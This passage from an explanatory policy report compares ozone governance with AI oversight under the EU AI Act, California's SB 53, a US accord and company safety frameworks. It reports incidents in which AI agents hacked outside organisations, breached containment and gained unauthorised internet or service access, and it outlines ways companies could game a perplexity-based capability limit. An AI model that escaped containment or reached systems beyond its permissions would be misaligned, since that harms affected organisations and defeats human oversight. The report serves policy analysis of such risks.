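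A routine reassessment of the parties' own production reports would have missed this, since those reports showed almost no production. But even with a global monitoring network, the discovery took about five years, and the stations were too sparse to locate the rest of the increase.

### What AI shares with ozone

| | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies; DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | A few companies train the most capable models, but anyone can copy a model once its weights are public |
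| Measurement | Stations sample the air without anyone's permission | Outside testers usually need the company's consent |
| Substitutes | The same companies could sell replacements | The dangerous ability is often what customers are paying for |
| Target | A molecule that never changes | New models every few months |

The first row is the best match. A rule that applied to a dozen companies would cover most frontier AI models, at least until someone published the weights of a comparable model.

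The comparison between ozone and AI is weakest on measurement. Laboratories can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from air samples, but there is no equivalent way to detect dangerous AI capabilities worldwide. The chips and electricity used in training can be measured, but they are poor guides to what a finished model can do. The July break-in came to light because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and relying on a company to notice is much less dependable than a network of monitoring stations.

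No substitute for the hospital agent could repair code equally well without also being able to find security holes, because both take the same skill. A partial substitute is to sell the agent only to customers the company has checked, which keeps most of the benefit but loses some sales. DuPont had a commercial reason to support a ban once it had alternatives to sell, and an AI company that already checks its customers might similarly welcome a rule requiring its rivals to do so.

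### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

Supporters argue that governments can't negotiate over a danger unless they describe it the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate and biodiversity. They recommend several complementary reports that cover benefits as well as risks, so that more countries take an interest. They also want policymakers to be involved, as they are at the IPCC. The IPCC has informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, including the Paris Agreement and its 1.5°C goal.

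One objection to IPCC-style assessment of AI is that it is too slow, which annual reports partly address. A more serious objection is that the IPCC reviews a large public literature, whereas companies hold much of the best evidence about AI and can choose what to release. Line-by-line approval wouldn't fix that, and it would let governments veto the wording of reports about their own companies. The timetable dispute shows that such a veto can extend to the schedule too. Sceptics can also point out that global emissions kept rising through all six IPCC assessments, so agreement on the facts was not enough to reduce them.

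The sceptics are right about government approval. A government can approve a report and still ignore it, as the 2018 talks showed, and getting its approval delays the report and removes paragraphs from it. The supporters have a better case on the IPCC's working practices, such as defining its probability terms and publishing an answer to every substantive comment. An AI panel could adopt these practices without giving governments any say over the text.

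The name may also point people to the wrong model. The ozone panels advised governments that had already agreed to meet on a fixed date with the power to tighten a limit, and the AI panels have no such meeting to report to. Copying the ozone model would mean first persuading governments to accept a limit, even a weak one. The 1987 treaty required only half the cut that scientists later found necessary, but it included a quick way to tighten the limit.

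## Who has to act when an AI risk assessment changes?

Some laws and agreements specify what happens after someone revises a judgement about AI risk, and the table starts with the most binding. No treaty sets a limit on AI that governments could tighten, as they tightened the limits on CFCs.

| Arrangement | Who can start a revision | What has to follow | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
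| EU qualified alert | A majority of the EU Panel | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act | No alert announced |
| EU computing threshold | European Commission | The new figure becomes law unless Parliament or EU governments object | Unchanged |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, at least once a year | The developer follows the framework it wrote | First official advice on definitions due by 1 January |
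| US accord | The companies and the White House | Nothing enforceable | Outside auditors due by 31 December |
| Company frameworks | The company | Whatever the company promised | Anthropic dropped a promise in February |
| UN Panel | Its members | Nothing | One report and one brief |

### The EU's qualified alert

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

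The EU Panel can press the Office to use these powers by sending it a *qualified alert*. The Panel has 60 members, who are not allowed to work for AI providers. If they learned that a new agent could lock patient records in hospitals across several countries, they would go through five steps.

1. Grounds. Under the AI Act's *Article 90*, the members need "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the class of models with the strictest duties.
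2. Drafting. Any members can begin an alert on their own initiative. They set out the facts and their reasons, and give a contact at the company.
3. Vote. A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 of the 60. Someone who doesn't vote therefore counts against the alert, unless the panel's rules apply a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing.
4. Decision. The AI Office has two weeks to open measures or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
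5. Measures. The Office informs the AI Board of EU governments and can then question the company, test the agent or demand changes, with three panel members advising.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, so it only has to decide whether to do so. The European Commission's regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. This gap is odd because ignoring a warning is more serious than refusing a request for documents.

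Two weeks is still quick for EU law. The final version of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets national regulators ask the AI Office to investigate a product that a company has built on its own model, but the Office can take four months to tell them whether it will.

The Office can act without waiting for an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes the first formal requests for information, which the Office sent on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

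The panel has so far acted through these requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members have contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic since a special meeting on 9 October. The Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account, dated 25 November, mentions no alert. An unpublished one could conceivably exist, because the regulation allows the panel's secretariat to withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

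Contributing questions is probably faster than winning 31 votes for an alert, and it suits a regulator that is already investigating. But outsiders can't tell which questions came from the panel or whether the Office rejected any. An alert would set a two-week deadline, after which the panel would know whether the Office had acted.

The Act's reach is also unclear. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that this raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company whose unreleased model broke out of a test could argue that the rules did not yet apply to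 it.

Signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) ask EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories include three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Removal from the market would have little effect on a company whose model had never been on sale, so fines and evaluations matter more for incidents like July's.

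### The computing threshold

The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "high-impact capabilities". *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

The Commission would make the change through a *delegated act*, which lets it change the details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. It first consults experts from each member state, then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, where EU governments sit. According to *Chapter XI* of the Act, either can block the change by objecting within three months. Either can also extend this period by another three months, according to *Article 97*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

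In the EU, the new figure takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts the act, unless someone objects. Adjustments to the ozone treaty take about as long, becoming binding six months after notice. But the Commission has no deadline for drafting an act. At the IPCC, by contrast, updates need active agreement, so a few governments can delay a timetable by withholding it.

The Commission has not used the power. The figure was still $10^{25}$ in September 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, and lawmakers did not change it when they amended the Act in July.

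Part of the difficulty is that the figure may be too high and too low at once. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model as capable as one that took $10^{25}$ operations in August 2024 would two years later need only

$$10^{25} \times 3^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

which is a ninth of the threshold. That is a reason to lower it. Meanwhile companies spend more on training, so models well behind the leaders also pass $10^{25}$, which is a reason to raise it. No single number can fix both problems.

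The Commission can, however, classify an individual model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. This is probably the more useful power. If a small company trained the hospital agent cheaply, the panel could report that model without waiting for a new threshold.

Someone would still have to know how capable the model was. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computing and test results.

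### California's yearly review

The strictest rules in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with over $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must write and publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

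The law is clearer than the EU's on unreleased models because it covers models that a company uses only internally. Its penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation, compared with an EU maximum of $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. It also remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

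That uncertainty matters a lot if the framework is vague. Suppose the hospital agent's developer has promised identity checks "as appropriate" once the agent reaches a certain skill level. If the agent reaches that level and the company does nothing, California's attorney general would have to prove that checks were appropriate. Even a company that made a precise promise could weaken it and publish its reasons, and the law would then hold the company to the weaker version.

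By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The legislature may ignore the recommendations, and the definitions change only if it passes a bill. In the EU, by contrast, a revised threshold takes effect unless lawmakers stop it.

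### The US accord and the companies' own frameworks

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) with the president. Its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

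The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards are. Without standards, they can check only whether companies keep their own commitments, which are limited in most cases.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

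They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Some had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat from earlier commitments. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company relaxes its safeguards whenever a rival does, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards even though nobody has concluded that the danger has fallen.

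The companies also had little independent oversight that could correct a judgement that suited them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores are somewhat harsh. The evaluators worked at SaferAI, which promotes stronger risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had also led the paper that supplied the benchmark. They scored documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would have done badly. They acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. But outsiders have to rely on the documents, and they can't hold a company to a vague one.

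In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the best score, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a serious argument for doing so, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a promise that depends on rivals is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when a pause is most needed.

### A declaration on the same day

No one has to respond to the UN Panel. Governments can take up its findings, but its September brief on the July incident shows how hard it is to tell whether they have.

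On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly, in an effort led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The declaration says AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX. Guterres welcomed it and noted its call to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold.

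The timing makes it doubtful that the declaration was a response to the brief, though it reads like one. Countries rarely agree on a text in an afternoon, and their leaders were gathering in New York that week anyway. The diplomats may have seen a draft of the brief, or they may have been reacting to the same break-in as the Panel. The declaration is better evidence that governments want somebody to have a duty to act than that the Panel influenced them.

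An institution that convened governments whenever AI crossed a threshold would supply part of what the ozone treaty has and AI governance lacks. But the declaration only asks countries to explore the idea. If they pursue it, they will have to decide who determines whether AI has crossed the threshold, and AI companies now disagree about that.

### What made companies stop in 2026

On 18 August, four weeks after confirming its agents' part in the July break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

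The first pause came 11 days before the EU's first requests for information, and the second began the day before the UN Panel's brief came out, so neither the requests nor the brief can have caused the pause that came before it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, describes the September pause as time for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents that the essay doesn't mention. In one incident, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

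Anthropic is a partial exception. It delayed the initial training of new advanced models by at least six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident. It had withdrawn its promise to pause on its own in February, so by the autumn it was holding back without having committed to do so. This may reflect well on its judgement, but it also shows that a written framework is a poor predictor of what a company will do.

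The dates rule out some causes but do not prove that the incidents alone were responsible. Lawyers, customers and worried staff may also have played a part. METR and Redwood Research, both outside assessors, helped establish what happened in July, but their work mattered after an incident, when the company already had strong reasons to listen. The EU Panel submitted its questions more than 11 weeks after OpenAI's confirmation, and Uuk reports that the Commission was still gathering information in late November.

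A company learns quickly from its own incidents because it suffers some of the harm. At the hospital, however, the first serious incident would harm patients. A binding duty to act is most useful in cases like this, where someone other than the company would suffer.

Voluntary pauses are also hard to verify. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and its rivals could say the same. A shared measure of progress would give the companies something to compare.

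### Who should choose the yardstick?

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, before each new *token* (a word or piece of a word), gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, then over $N$ tokens

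$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 and then 1/4 would have $L \approx 1.04$ and a perplexity of about 2.8. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's own published values of $L$ are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to under 2.3. This seemingly small change spans the progress from fluent conversation to the company's recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity.

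Pachocki's best argument is that ordinary tests become less useful as models improve. Models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. Perplexity also applies to the first stage of training, before anyone adapts the model to particular jobs, so a limit based on it could take effect before a company discovers a dangerous ability.

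Altman and Brockman built on this on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards to pass each limit. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

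Pachocki concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, which makes any limit hard to place. A regulator could choose 0.75, for example, but could not know whether the hospital agent becomes dangerous at 0.70 or 0.78. The hospital threshold of eight hours' work is crude, but at least it measures breaking into computers.

The score also doesn't measure what a model learns later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. The progress between them came mostly from later training and teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2.

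Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and a long token is harder to guess than a short one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this comparability problem, and that Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. OpenAI calculated its scores on internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them.

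Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last two objections are the most serious because they concern what companies would do once the score mattered. A limit on capability would give companies, which usually try to score well on benchmarks, a reason to score poorly. A company could leave text like the test's out of its training data, which would lower its model's score without making the model worse at anything else. Or it could stop the first stage of training just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable but hardly raise its score, so the model would still be within the rules.

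OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less about perplexity than this suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. They disagree more about who should decide. OpenAI proposes an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block a model's training or release. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

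Neither of OpenAI's proposals names anyone to enforce the limits. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Amodei's plan is stronger here, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that standards modelled on Anthropic's best practice would be good enough, because he considers that practice woefully inadequate.

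Altman and Brockman are right that society must decide how far AI should exceed human ability, since that is a political question. Measuring that distance is a technical problem, and company staff have to help because they know best how a company could cheat on the measurement. But they should not choose the measure alone, because each company can work out privately which measure would stop its rivals first and will be tempted to find scientific reasons for preferring it.

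NIST's contests for encryption methods suggest a better way to choose a measure. A public body could publish several candidates and invite everyone, including the companies, to build a dangerous model that passes. Researchers would then find many of the tricks before any rule depended on the measure. An outside tester could also keep the test passages secret, replace them often, and score models per character of text, so that differences between their tokens wouldn't affect the results. Perplexity would still not reflect later training, so it would need a companion test of what finished models can do.

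The EU already has most of the procedures it needs for revision. The Commission's power to change the computing threshold also lets it add benchmarks and indicators, and in November the EU Panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations. Experts could recommend a new measure, the Commission could adopt it, and elected politicians could stop it. The main weakness is delay, because agents could improve a great deal during a six-month objection period. The Commission could save much of that time by adopting a schedule of future limits in a single act. Each later limit would then take effect unless politicians intervened to stop it.

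The US accord may settle the matter sooner, since its minimum standards are due at the end of January. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. If the six companies write the standards themselves, they could end up choosing the measure, setting the limit and reporting their own scores. The auditors they hire in December could at least check those scores, provided that someone other than the companies holds the test.
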